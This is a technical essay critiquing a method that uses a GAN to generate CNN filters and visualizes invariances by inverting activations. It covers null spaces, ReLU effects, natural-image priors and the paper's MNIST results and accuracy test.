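An exact match requires Jₓδx = −J_zδz, so an image change can cancel a filter change only if the layer responds to the image change. A change in the null space of Jₓ gives Jₓδx = 0 and cancels nothing. The grid therefore shows image changes that compensate for altered filters, not changes that leave the layer's output the same. In the rotation example, the unaltered bank produces (1, 0) for x and (0.995, 0.0998) for the matched image, so the layer isn't invariant to this rotation in the sense defined at the beginning. Checking whether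 the classifier's final answer stays the same requires running the matched image through the unaltered network.

The most visible changes may well be ones the layer responds to only weakly. If the layer's sensitivity (singular value) along some direction in the image is 0.1, the image has to change by 10 units in that direction to offset one unit of change in the profile. The number of descent steps and the prior both limit this change. The table gives the image change that offsets one unit at full convergence, after 1,000 steps of size 0.1, and at full convergence with the penalty 0.1‖x'‖². The last column omits the shift c, which all cells share.

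| Sensitivity of the layer | No prior, full convergence | No prior, 1,000 steps | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 8.6 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

Stopping early thus acts as an unstated prior in favour of x. The image should change a lot along a direction to which the layer barely responds, but it changes so slowly that a search of ordinary length makes little progress. Kilcher and colleagues do not report the number of steps or the weight of Ψ, and either could determine whether changes along such a direction appear in the grid.

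A prior can also move the image within the null space. Suppose a filter reads only the first pixel, with weight 1 + z, and x is (1, 1). At z = 0.1, the first pixel must fall to 0.909 to restore the response. The second pixel doesn't affect the response, so without a prior it stays at 1. If the prior penalizes the difference between neighbouring pixels, the second pixel also falls to 0.909. The prior therefore causes half of the uniform darkening, which could be mistaken for an effect of the layer alone.

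### Starting from the digit

Mahendran and Vedaldi started their searches from random noise, so all the information about the picture came from the recorded activations and the prior. In a longer version of the work, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), they explain that runs differ partly because gradient descent searches locally and, more fundamentally, because of the network's invariances.

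Kilcher and colleagues start every search from x instead. Whatever the layer discards, descent without a prior copies from x into every cell.

In large networks, an image optimized from noise can nearly match a photograph's activations and still be mostly the noise it started from. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, started from random pixels and, without a prior, matched the activations that a target photograph produced in a network's second-to-last layer. They then showed people the result next to the starting noise and the target, and asked which of the two it resembled more. For three ordinary networks trained on ImageNet, people chose the target in 0%, 0% and about 5% of cases.

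The same test gave 93% to 99.5% for networks of the same three designs that had undergone adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to cause mistakes. So the starting image's contribution depends heavily on the network. It also depends on the layer. A first layer with thousands of activations and few inactive units may leave no null space, in which case the starting image can affect the result only through incomplete convergence and local minima. Nanda and colleagues report that their results hardly depended on the starting image, but they compared only two kinds of noise, which provides little evidence about starting from a clean digit.

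A matched image in the grids that looks like a proper handwritten digit is therefore weak evidence that the profile or the generated filters contain the information needed to draw one, because much of the digit may come from x. Running the same search from noise would test this, since features that reappear regardless of the starting point are determined by the profile and the prior.

Starting from x still has two advantages. If each cell started from separate noise, neighbouring images would differ at random in everything the layer discards, and the effect of the code would be hard to see. Near the centre of the grid, x is also close to a solution, so the search is less likely to end at an unrelated image. Starting from x therefore suits a method meant to show how an image changes with the code, but it is a poor way to find out how much an image can vary without changing the layer's activations.

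### Inactive units and searches that get stuck

If the profile consists of the first layer's raw filter responses, the squared mismatch is a convex function of the pixels, so every local minimum is global and solutions differ only by vectors in the null space of the filter map. Adding a ReLU or choosing a deeper layer generally makes the objective non-convex, as Mahendran and Vedaldi note.

*ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) describes how a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into convex regions called polytopes. Within each polytope, the same units are active and the network is a fixed linear map plus a constant. With the filters held fixed, Jₓ stays the same while the search remains in one polytope. Each inactive unit contributes a row of zeros to Jₓ, so switching a unit off can enlarge the null space but never shrink it.

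This alone can undo the rotation found earlier. Apply ReLU to the two rotating filters, again with x = (1, 0). At z = 0.1 the raw responses are 0.995 and −0.0998, and ReLU turns the latter into 0. The target for that unit is also 0, so the unit already matches. Only the other filter affects the search, and the result is (1.005, 0.0005), as if the bank had one filter. At z = −0.1 both units are active, and the search recovers the rotation, giving (0.995, −0.0998) if pixels may be negative. The grid therefore changes when z is negative but barely changes when z is positive.

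It can also stop the search short of a match. Take x = (1, 0.05), which has the profile (1, 0.05) at z = 0. At z = 0.1 the second raw response is −0.05, so its activation is 0 where the target is 0.05. Small changes to the pixels don't affect an inactive unit, so its gradient is zero. The first activation is already 1.000, which matches its target, so it doesn't move the image either. The search stays at x with a mismatch of 0.05, although the rotated image (0.990, 0.150) would match exactly. In a grid, this failure would look like a region where the digit doesn't change, which a reader might mistake for stability.

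Inactive units can also have the opposite effect. Behrmann and colleagues show that removing one filter can leave a group of very similar filters that barely respond to certain directions. For example, the filters (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1) and (0, 1) together have a sensitivity of 1.01 to the second pixel. Once ReLU sets the last filter's output to zero, the sensitivity is 0.14. That pixel must then change about seven times as much to compensate for the same change in the profile, so a digit may change abruptly between neighbouring cells because a few units have switched off.

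When units switch on or off, the result is also less closely tied to the starting point. *Regularization of Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2025) shows that gradient descent with a fixed step converges to the solution nearest its starting point if the directions that are invisible at that solution are also invisible at all images around it. This condition holds within a polytope. When the search crosses into another polytope, a previously invisible direction may become visible, and the search can start to alter details it had so far kept from x.

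### How far to move the code

The width of the grid, ξ, determines which of these descriptions applies. In the rotation example, the linear prediction is (1, z) and the exact match is (cos z, sin z). They differ by 0.005 at z = 0.1 and by 0.49, nearly half the length of the image, at z = 1. A grid that reaches this far is curved, and the change at each corner is not the sum of the changes along the edges.

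If ξ is very small, the cells look almost identical, and the shift due to the prior may be larger than any effect of the code. If ξ is large, more units switch on and off, and the starting image is a worse guess for the cells at the edge. For codes with variance 1, about 95% of a coordinate's training values lie between −2 and 2. The generator G was trained on few values outside that range, and D and Q did little there to keep its filters sensible.

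Kilcher and colleagues do not state their value of ξ, so their grids can show the direction in which a digit changes but not how much the code had to change. It would help to print the mismatch in each cell and to start the search for edge cells from their matched neighbours instead of from x. If the two starting points led to different images for a cell, its image would depend on the search path as well as on the filters.

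## The natural-image prior and how much it decides

Many images usually match a given activation profile, and the penalty Ψ(x') helps determine which of them appears in the grid. Kilcher and colleagues took this penalty from Mahendran and Vedaldi, who had designed it for networks trained on photographs. One part of the penalty keeps pixels within a normal range of brightness, and the other keeps neighbouring pixels similar.

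Choosing a penalty Ψ amounts to assuming which images are common, which is why it is called a "prior", a term from probability theory. Suppose an image x has a probability density proportional to e^(−Ψ(x)) before anyone records its activations, so that images with a high penalty are rare. If the recorded activations contain Gaussian noise, the most probable image given those activations is the one that minimizes the squared mismatch plus Ψ, with a relative weight that depends on the amount of noise.

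### Penalties on extreme pixels and on contrast

The first part of the penalty that Mahendran and Vedaldi use is the α-norm,

R_α(x) = Σ |xᵢ|^α

where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i after subtracting the mean, and α is 6. Such a high power hardly affects ordinary pixels but strongly penalizes extreme ones. A pixel 64 levels from the mean adds only 1/64 as much as a pixel 128 levels away, while one 256 levels away adds 64 times as much. Some networks need this limit because they normalize contrast internally, so multiplying every pixel value by the same number doesn't change their output. In the longer version of their paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi added a hard limit on each pixel's brightness. They kept the α-norm as well, because with the hard limit alone many pixels ended up at the extremes.

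The second part compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

R_V(x) = Σ ((x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²)^(β/2)

With β = 1 this is the total variation of the image. The exponent β determines how the penalty treats a sharp edge compared with a gradual one. For example, a patch of 4 by 4 pixels might go from black (0) on the left to white (1) on the right. Each row is 0, 0, 1, 1 if the edge is sharp and 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 if it is gradual. All rows in a patch are the same, so only horizontal differences contribute to the penalty.

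With β = 1, a sharp row has a penalty of 1, and a gradual row has a penalty of ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓, which is also 1. The whole patch has a penalty of 4 either way. With β = 2, a sharp row still has a penalty of 1, but a gradual row has a penalty of only 3 × (⅓)², or ⅓. The gradual patch then has a penalty of 1.33, a third of the sharp patch's, so a search with β = 2 tends to blur edges.

With β = 1 the search has a different problem, because pooling and skipped positions make some pixels affect the activations more than others. Suppose the activations require one particular pixel to be white and leave the rest of the patch free. The search can leave a single white dot on black or surround the dot with a soft halo, for example ⅓ in the four nearest pixels and ⅙ in the four diagonal ones. The table adds these two patterns to the edges.

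| Pattern | Penalty with β = 1 | Penalty with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge | 4 | 4 |
| Gradual edge | 4 | 1.33 |
| Single white pixel on black | 3.41 | 4 |
| White pixel with a soft halo | 5.34 | 2.67 |

With β = 1, the single dot has a lower penalty than the halo, because the penalty depends on the size of the brightness change and the length of its boundary, which is very short for a dot. Mahendran and Vedaldi found such spikes in their inversions, at the positions the network samples. The spikes disappeared with β = 2, which gives the halo the lower penalty, but the images looked washed out.

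Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β = 2 for most of their work even though it describes photographs less well. In a typical photograph, most neighbouring pixels are nearly equal and a few, at the outlines of objects, differ a lot. Exponents below 1 fit this pattern better but would make the spikes worse. In the longer version, they add that with β = 2 the term is a quadratic penalty on differences rather than true total variation.

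### Setting the weights

The mismatch and the two penalties have different scales, so their sum means little until someone sets their weights. Mahendran and Vedaldi minimize

‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖²/‖Φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x)

where Φ₀ is the target. Dividing by ‖Φ₀‖² gives a perfect match a loss of 0 and an image that produces no activations at all a loss of 1, whichever layer they invert. The factor σ is the average length of a natural image, treated as a vector. It lets the search work with an image of length about 1 while the network receives one of normal brightness.

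For an image of height H and width W, they suggest a brightness weight of λ_α ≈ σ^α/(HWB^α), where B is the usual limit of the pixel range, such as 128. The α-norm term is then about 1 if most pixels are near the limit. The smoothness weight is λ_V ≈ σ^β/(HW(aB)^β), where a is a small fraction such as 1%. With a at 1%, that term is about 1 if neighbouring pixels typically differ by 1% of B, or 1.3 brightness levels when B is 128.

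These formulas only supply a starting point. Mahendran and Vedaldi could have tuned the weights only to minimize the mismatch, but they also judged the pictures by eye because they wanted visually meaningful results. Their images therefore reflect human judgement in both the form of the penalty and its strength.

### Inverting twenty layers at three strengths

Their main experiment measured how this choice affects the match. They recorded the activations of 100 ImageNet validation photographs in an AlexNet-type network, which has 20 layers if ReLU, pooling and normalization each count as one. For every layer, they searched for matching images, starting from random noise, with β = 2, a fixed brightness weight, and a smoothness weight of 0.5, 5 or 50. The table gives the average remaining mismatch for three of the layers, as a percentage of the typical distance between the activations of two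 different photographs.

| Layer | Weight 0.5 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Third convolution | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Last layer (1,000 class scores) | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

A hundredfold increase in the smoothness weight quadruples the error in the first layer but adds only about three percentage points in the last. The first layer's activations largely determine the picture's fine detail, so a smoother picture can't reproduce them. In the last layer, a rough picture and a smooth one can produce nearly the same class scores, so the prior decides between them. The prior therefore influences the picture most in the layers where it increases the error least, and a low error there is weak evidence that the picture shows what the network responds to.

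Mahendran and Vedaldi chose a penalty of 0.5 for the first six layers, 5 for the next six and 50 for the last eight. For the last layer, they accepted the largest of the three errors to get a more readable picture. A much weaker penalty gave matches that were accurate but looked unnatural, and from these they concluded that such networks have many unnatural inputs that produce almost the same activations as a photograph.

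In the longer version, Mahendran and Vedaldi checked whether the remaining errors matter to the classifier. With the prior weighted suitably for each layer, the classifier gave more than 80% of the inversions the same label as the original photograph in most cases. They also asked 13 people to compare pairs of inversions made with no prior, a weak one or a strong one, and to choose the picture whose content was easier to understand. Using at least a weak prior was always better than using none, and a strong prior was clearly better for the deepest layers. This suggests that the prior makes the pictures easier to interpret, but the participants did not judge whether the pictures represented the network's invariances fairly.

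When a penalty is simple, its mathematical form can help separate the penalty's effects from the network's. For example, some inversions from deep layers contained large green areas. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute these to the networks, because their penalty treats all colour channels alike and so can't favour green. Such reasoning is much harder when the prior is a trained network.

### Priors learned from images

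Smoothness is a crude description of photographs, since a blurred grey image is smoother than any photograph of a real scene. Later methods replace the smoothness prior with a model that has learned from images what they usually look like.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to predict a photograph from the activations it produces in the first. Because training minimizes the squared error between predicted and real pixels, the best prediction for a given set of activations is the average of all natural images that produce them, weighted by how common they are. The prior comes entirely from the training photographs. If a layer retains no information about whether an object is on the left or right, the average contains a faint copy on both sides, so blur in the prediction indicates invariance in the layer.

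On AlexNet, Dosovitskiy and Brox's results conflicted with those of Mahendran and Vedaldi. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions, which used a smoothness prior, were sharper, but those from the higher layers completely lost the colours and positions of objects. Dosovitskiy and Brox's averaged images were blurry but kept the colours and approximate positions, even when reconstructed from the class scores. They concluded that the higher layers are much less invariant to colour and pose than one might expect.

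Both results can be right, because they concern different sets of images. Most real photographs that produce certain activations may have similar colours, while other images in the larger set of all smooth images may produce nearly the same activations with entirely different colours. A layer can therefore be informative about colour among real photographs and nearly invariant to it among all smooth images. The matches among smooth images are also only approximate, so the remaining mismatch may contain some information about colour.

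A learned prior can also add information that the activations lack. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this with HOG, a hand-designed summary of the edge directions in an image. They computed HOG from greyscale versions of photographs, so it contained no colour, and trained a network to predict the original colour photographs from it. The predicted sky, sea, grass and trees often had the right colours. The network left other areas, such as people, grey, and occasionally chose a wrong colour. Someone who did not know how HOG works might have concluded from the green grass that HOG records colour.

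Another approach, the deep image prior, needs no training images. It uses a convolutional network with random initial weights to turn a fixed noise pattern into a picture. The search adjusts this network's weights instead of the pixels, and relies on the fact that convolutional networks tend to produce coherent shapes more easily than static. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) used this prior to test how much noise they could add to a layer's activations and still recover the photograph. They measured the noise as a correlation distance, which is 0 for identical activation patterns and 1 for uncorrelated ones. In the first convolutional layer of VGG19, recovery succeeded up to an average distance of 0.81.

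Part of this tolerance could come from the generator, which removes noise from any picture. Onoo and colleagues therefore repeated the test without VGG19, adding noise directly to the pixels and fitting the generator to the noisy picture. The tolerance fell to 0.32, so the prior alone can't explain the results for the first layer, or for the first layers of VGG19's second and third blocks, which reached 0.78 and 0.73. In the fourth block the figure was 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between images, so it's unclear whether it differs from the prior's own tolerance. The same control would suit any inversion method, since replacing the layer with one that discards nothing isolates the prior's effect. The deep image prior also failed with the CLIP family of networks, where the search often ended in a patch of a single colour.

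Diffusion models provide the most realistic pictures. They learn to remove noise from images and can generate a new one by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) added a trainable part to an existing diffusion model so that a classifier's last feature map, which still records positions, guides the generation. In a test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the generated images looked natural, but their activations matched the target only loosely. The median cosine similarity, which would be 1 for activations in the same proportions, was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.61 for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. The classifier's top label matched the one it gave the original photograph in 63% of cases for ResNet50 and 76% for ConvNeXt.

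Neukirch and colleagues also trained versions that received only the average of the feature map over all positions. Their pictures were worse but still acceptable, while the similarity dropped to between 0.09 and 0.18 and the first label agreed in only about a fifth of cases. So a realistic picture is not evidence of a close match. If an object in one of these pictures differs from the original, the layer may be invariant to the difference, or the decoder may have failed to match the target.

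Such a decoder would also be hard to use for a grid of altered filters, because each cell has its own filter bank and Neukirch and colleagues need a new decoder for every network and layer. They also warn that modified feature maps may fall outside what the decoder learned to handle. Guided diffusion avoids the retraining because it leaves the diffusion model unchanged and steers each cleaning step with the gradient of the mismatch.

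In *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared guided diffusion with two other ways of generating images to match the same target features. The features came either from a picture a person was looking at or from electrical recordings of the person's brain, which the study aims to use to identify the picture. One alternative adjusted pixels from random noise without an explicit prior, and the other used a deep image prior. The diffusion search also penalised squared differences between neighbouring pixels and values outside the normal range, similar to the two terms from 2015. Li and colleagues report that stronger priors can make images more plausible while changing the identity, pose or layout of what they show. Their evidence is a set of examples for four pictures, chosen partly for their visual quality, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

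A mismatched prior does not always ruin the result. In *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) restored noisy pictures of faces with a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms, and pictures of bedrooms with a model trained only on faces. They found that weak and strong natural-image priors can have similar local spatial structure. But their data were degraded versions of the pictures themselves. The AlexNet experiment suggests that a wrong prior would do more harm in a deep layer, whose activations leave more of the picture undetermined.

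### Three regularizers and one perceptual test

Conclusions about a network can therefore depend on the prior, and Nanda and colleagues measured how much. They asked whether images that produce nearly the same activations also look alike to people. Earlier studies had disagreed, and the team suspected that the cause was the penalty, or regularizer, used in the search.

Their objective is the length of the mismatch, divided by the length of the target, plus λR(x). They compared three choices of R:

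- No regularizer, so R(x) = 0.
- A human-leaning regularizer, which favours images that people can interpret. This group includes the smoothness penalty, but the results they report come from a different member of it. At every step, the search changes the image's colours, scale and rotation slightly at random, so the image has to match the target despite these changes.
- An adversarial regularizer, which pushes the image away from the target in appearance. It rewards a large distance according to LPIPS, a standard measure of visual difference that uses the early layers of a trained image network.

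They inverted 100 images for each network. The perceptual test was the two-alternative forced choice described earlier, in which a person chooses between the target and the starting noise. If the network and the person ignore the same changes, the person should choose the target.

People took this test only on images made without a regularizer. Their results were the 5.3% for a standard ResNet50 and the 99.5% for an adversarially trained one. The spread that Nanda and colleagues report for the standard network suggests that two of the three participants never chose the target and the third chose it 16% of the time. In a second task, participants matched each inverted image to one of three photographs. They were right 38% of the time for the standard network, close to the 33% expected by chance, and 99% of the time for the adversarially trained one. When the three photographs were deliberately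 similar, accuracy for the adversarially trained network fell only to 97%.

To compare the regularizers, Nanda and colleagues used LPIPS instead of human judges. The table gives the percentage of images closer to the target than to the noise by LPIPS distance.

| ImageNet network | No regularizer | Human-leaning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard training | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 42% | 47% | 0.3% |
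| ResNet50, adversarial training | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| VGG16, adversarial training | 56% | 56% | 11% |

The human-leaning regularizer had its largest effects on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An adversarially trained VGG16 rose from 0.25% without a regularizer to 41% with this one, and InceptionV3 rose from 23% to 65%. Four networks with standard training rose from 0% to between 21% and 27%. The same network can therefore seem to share almost none of human perception or a good part of it, depending on the regularizer, which has nothing to do with the network's weights.

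The adversarial regularizer sharply lowered nearly every network's score. No CIFAR-10 network scored above 3%, and only two of the ImageNet networks stayed above 1%. Even those two fell below 5% with different starting noise. Adversarial training had made the images that an unconstrained search finds look right to people, but images that look wrong could still match the network's activations.

LPIPS is only a rough substitute for people, however. It ranks networks similarly, but in the direct comparison the adversarially trained ResNet50 scored 54% with LPIPS and 99.5% with people. LPIPS scores also differed between versions of the measure, in several cases by 35 percentage points or more, so the small differences between the first two columns for adversarially trained ImageNet networks are not meaningful. The adversarial column is weaker still because LPIPS was both the penalty that the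 search maximized and the measure of its success, which favors the search. People might have recognized more of these images.

### When a search should include a prior

Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a regularizer. They found that the human-leaning regularizer makes agreement with people seem too high, while the adversarial one makes almost every network look equally bad. I find this convincing for their purpose, because if a penalty pushes every result towards something recognizable, recognizable results no longer distinguish one network from another.

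They also give an example in which the prior excludes the right answer. When the target was random noise, the human-leaning search failed to reconstruct it, because this kind of regularizer removes fine, high-contrast detail. The original image always matches its own activations perfectly, so a prior that rules it out has replaced part of the evidence with an assumption. A search without the regularizer isn't neutral either, because the starting image then determines whatever the activations don't.

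A natural-image prior is useful because it steers the search towards the kind of images a classifier is meant for. As Mahendran and Vedaldi argue, training on natural images leaves a network's behaviour on other inputs practically unspecified, and nobody uses it on them. Suppose a layer ignores both the slant of a digit and a faint pattern of static. Without a prior, a search from noise would probably return static. That result would be correct, but it would miss the slant, which matters to someone who wants to know how the classifier treats handwriting. Repeating the search would hardly help, because unnatural directions vastly outnumber natural ones in a large null space.

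The two positions conflict less once one separates the claims a matched image can support. If a search finds a natural-looking image with negligible mismatch, the layer responds to it as it does to the original, however strongly the prior influenced the search. One such image is enough to show that the layer ignores a particular change, but not that it ignores only changes of this kind or that most images with the same activations look natural. Those claims are about the whole equivalence set, and the prior restricts which part of that set the search can reach.

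This makes a prior the right choice for finding natural changes that a network ignores, provided that the mismatch stays small. In the AlexNet figures it is often large, particularly for early layers. One remedy is to fix the largest acceptable mismatch in advance, then find the image with the lowest penalty among those within that limit. Every picture would then match about equally well, whereas with a fixed weight the match can be poor in one case and good in another.

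### The penalty on handwritten digits

Kilcher and colleagues wanted to see which transformations of the data a network ignores, so their method needs a prior. They say only that they use the one from Mahendran and Vedaldi, without giving values for α, β or the weights. They experimented only on MNIST digits, which differ from photographs in ways that affect both penalties.

Most of a digit image is pure black, the ink is nearly white, and the edges between them are only a pixel or two wide. MNIST pixels average about 33 on the scale from 0 to 255. Subtracting this mean puts the background at −33 and full ink at 222, so with α = 6 a full-ink pixel adds about 90,000 times as much to the penalty as a background pixel. Dimming the ink from 255 to 200 would cut its contribution by about 80%. A term that only keeps photographs within their normal range can therefore push the strokes of a digit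 towards grey.

The smoothness term is also much more sensitive to some changes to a stroke than to others. Suppose a straight white stroke is 20 pixels long and 2 wide, with a brightness of 1 on black. With β = 2, each pair of neighbouring pixels across its boundary adds 1 to the term, for a total of 44. The table shows how altering the stroke changes this total.

| Change to the stroke | Smoothness penalty (β = 2) |
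|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| 3 pixels wide instead of 2 | 46 |
| 18 pixels long instead of 20 | 40 |
| 10% dimmer | 35.6 |
| A one-pixel gap in the middle | 46 |

Making the stroke 50% thicker barely raises the penalty, while dimming it by 10% lowers the penalty by 19%. Closing a gap also lowers the penalty if the gap is shorter than the stroke is wide. This can matter in handwriting, where a small gap may distinguish a 3 from an 8. A reader who sees a stroke fade, soften or close up in a grid can't attribute the change to the network without knowing the weight of the prior.

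The penalty contains no information about digits. Moving or bending a stroke barely changes it, and a smooth blob can score as well as a well-formed 3. If a matched image looks like a digit, its shape must come from the starting image or from the activations. A generator trained on MNIST would be a more accurate prior for handwriting, but it would turn almost every result into a digit, even where the layer's activations had completely lost the shape. The cruder penalty is safer in this respect for a method meant to reveal unfamiliar invariances.

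The prior's strength depends on the scale of a layer's activations as well as on the weights, so copying the weights from the AlexNet experiment would not settle it. The formula that Kilcher and colleagues give does not divide the squared mismatch by the size of the target. If all of a layer's activations were twice as large, the squared mismatch would be four times as large and the same prior would have a quarter of the influence. The same settings can therefore give a strong prior in one layer and a weak one in another, which makes grids from different layers harder to compare.

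Repeating each grid without the prior, and then with it at two or three strengths, would show how much the prior contributed. The images might well stay readable without it, because every search starts from a clean digit instead of noise. If a stroke changes at every strength and the activation mismatch is small, the change would be hard to attribute to the prior. A change that grows with the prior's strength and also appears in the centre cell, where the filters are unchanged, would come from the prior.

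## What the grids showed for handwritten digits

*Parametrizing filters of a CNN with a GAN* tests the method on one network that classifies MNIST digits. The network has five convolutional layers with ReLU and max-pooling, plus batch normalization, which rescales each channel by its mean and spread over a batch of images. Kilcher and colleagues trained it for 10 epochs (passes through the training images). They then trained separate filter generators for its second and fourth layers. They expected high-level, highly non-linear changes from the fourth layer because it is near the end of the network. They expected simpler changes from the second layer, confined to small groups of pixels.

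### How to read a grid

The original digit is in the middle of each grid, and each axis varies one coordinate of the latent code. If a stroke gets steadily thicker from left to right, thicker strokes compensate, at least roughly, for the horizontal coordinate's effect on the filters.

The same direction can't be compared across grids, because the two coordinates are chosen at random and Kilcher and colleagues do not say whether the grids share them or share a starting code. If one digit thickens towards the right of its grid and another leans over, the digits may be responding differently to the same filter change, or the grids may vary different coordinates. Running several digits with the same starting code and the same two coordinates would settle this. It would also show whether a coordinate consistently controls one property, such as slant, as two of the codes did when Chen and colleagues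 generated whole digits.

The main text of *Parametrizing filters of a CNN with a GAN* has 20 panels for the fourth layer and six for the second, and an appendix adds more for the fourth. Kilcher and colleagues don't explain how they chose the digits or how many grids they made in total.

### Shape in the fourth layer, brightness and stroke width in the second

For the fourth layer, Kilcher and colleagues report "highly nonlinear and high-level transformations" of the digits. For the second layer, they report much lower-level changes and name two, brightness and stroke width. They don't describe any individual digit in words or discuss whether any cell in a grid looks like a different digit from the one in the middle. The findings are therefore judgements by eye, and the researchers had predicted them in advance.

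Kilcher and colleagues contrast their results with "linear and affine transformations", so by "non-linear" they probably mean changes of shape that no combination of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing can produce. In another sense, any fixed warp of an image is linear, even one that bends a digit, because each new pixel is a copy or a weighted average of old ones. One could test for non-linearity in the first sense by finding the shift, rotation, scaling and shear that bring the original digit closest to each matched image, and reporting how much difference is left. Without such a figure, it's hard to say how far the fourth-layer grids go beyond the simple transformations that the method was meant to surpass.

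The layers differed as predicted, which counts in the method's favour, but some of that contrast might also appear in an untrained network. Units in later layers depend on larger patches of the image. Kilcher and colleagues call their architecture "standard" and don't give the filter sizes, but with 3-by-3 filters and 2-by-2 max-pooling after every layer, a second-layer unit would cover 8 by 8 pixels and a fourth-layer unit 38 by 38, more than the whole digit. Small local adjustments can often make up for a change in second-layer filters, while a change in the fourth layer may require coordinated adjustments across the digit. Running the method on a network with random weights would show how much of the contrast comes from this geometry and how much from training.

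Brightness has an even simpler explanation. If the generator makes all the second-layer filter weights 10% larger and changes nothing else, the activations arriving from the first layer must shrink by about 9% to restore the original response. ReLU and max-pooling both preserve such scaling, so in a network without biases or batch normalization, dimming the digit by the same 9% has exactly this effect. A generator that only rescaled its filters would therefore produce a row of fading digits. The same would happen in the fourth layer, so this can't explain the difference between the layers, but it does mean that a change in brightness could reflect only the length of the filters.

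The natural-image prior may contribute to both second-layer changes, since it favours dimmer strokes and barely penalises thicker ones. But it can't produce differences between cells by itself.

### The accuracy test

The grids are only useful if the generated filters are reasonable substitutes for the real ones. To check this, Kilcher and colleagues drew ten random codes and generated a filter bank from each. They passed every image through all ten banks, fed the average of the results to the next layer, and retrained all the later layers. The resulting network classified 98.2% of test images correctly, compared with 97.1% for the original.

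They reasoned that averaging over the banks amounts to pooling over the transformations the generator has learned, and that this pooling shouldn't reduce accuracy if those transformations are irrelevant to the task.

On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the number of errors fell from about 290 to about 180. The choice of test images alone would rarely produce such a large gap. Variation between training runs might produce it, and Kilcher and colleagues report only one result for each network.

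One difficulty is that convolution is linear in the filters. If h stands for the activations arriving from the layer below and ∗ for convolution, then

(1/10) Σ h ∗ G(zᵢ) = h ∗ [(1/10) Σ G(zᵢ)]

The left side is the average that Kilcher and colleagues describe, and the right side is the output of a single filter bank whose weights are the mean of the ten banks' weights. So if they averaged before ReLU, as their formula suggests, the test used one mean filter bank and did not require any of the ten to work.

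Two poor filters can have a perfect average. The table shows two altered versions of the edge filter (−1, 1) applied to the row of pixels 0, 0, 255, 255, 0.

| Filter | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| (−1.2, 0.8) | 0, 204, −102, −306 | 0, 204, 0, 0 |
| (−0.8, 1.2) | 0, 306, 102, −204 | 0, 306, 102, 0 |
| Average of the two results | 0, 255, 0, −255 | 0, 255, 51, 0 |
| Original (−1, 1) | 0, 255, 0, −255 | 0, 255, 0, 0 |

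The second filter responds to a uniformly bright area, where there is no edge. Averaging before ReLU cancels this error completely, but averaging after ReLU leaves half of it, which makes the test more demanding.

If the weights vary independently from code to code, averaging ten banks cancels enough of the variation that the mean is typically about a third as far from the centre of the generated distribution as a single bank is (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). If that centre is near the real filters, the test mostly measured how well a slightly blurred copy of the original layer performs.

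The order of averaging and ReLU also affects whether the operation is useful as pooling. Averaging the two-pixel filters (2, 1) and (1, 2) gives (1.5, 1.5), whose response stays the same when the pixels are swapped, as intended. But this response is 4.5 for (0, 3), (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and every other image with the same total brightness, so averaging the filters discards far more than the order of the pixels. If we instead subtract 4 from each filter's response and apply ReLU before averaging, the images (0, 3) and (3, 0) both give 1, while (1.5, 1.5) gives 0.5. The result is still unaffected by the swap, but it now differs between the even image and the uneven ones.

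I think retraining is the bigger problem because it affects the test whatever the order. If a generated bank swapped two channels, the original later layers would apply their weights to the wrong channels, but retrained layers would learn the new arrangement. A bank can therefore pass the test even if it could not replace the original layer in the network whose invariances are being studied.

Retraining may also explain why accuracy rose. Pooling over irrelevant changes should leave accuracy about the same, or perhaps improve it slightly. But the original network's accuracy was only 97.1%, and convolutional networks had already passed 99% on MNIST in the late 1990s. The later layers could therefore have improved with more training, whichever filters came before them.

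Kilcher and colleagues don't report two controls that would separate these effects. Keeping the original fourth-layer filters and retraining the later layers for equally long would show how much the extra training contributes. Using random filters of similar size, again with retraining, would show how well the later layers can do with arbitrary filters. Digits are easy enough that the network might do quite well in this second control.

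A more direct test would insert one generated bank at a time into the otherwise unchanged network and measure accuracy, since the profile in each grid cell comes from a single bank. The spread across banks would matter as much as the average. *HyperGAN* (Ratzlaff and Li, 2019) comes closer to such a test. It generates the weights of every layer of a classifier and uses the resulting networks to label MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, so their accuracy directly measures how well the generated weights work. However, its aim was to build large, varied ensembles that are less overconfident on unfamiliar data, rather than to find invariances.

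### Do the generated filters differ from one another?

Good accuracy would mean little if the generator returned the real filters for every code. Kilcher and colleagues checked for this with multidimensional scaling, which places high-dimensional points on a flat page so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. They plotted the original filters alongside filters generated from random codes, with a separate colour for each filter position in the bank. Each colour forms a cluster, and they conclude from the large size of the clusters that the generator produces a wide variety of substitutes for each real filter.

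The plot rules out the most obvious failure, a generator that ignores its code. The GAN objective alone would have permitted this. The exact sizes of the clusters are less reliable, because a flat page can't preserve most high-dimensional distances. For example, four points can't all be equally far apart on a page.

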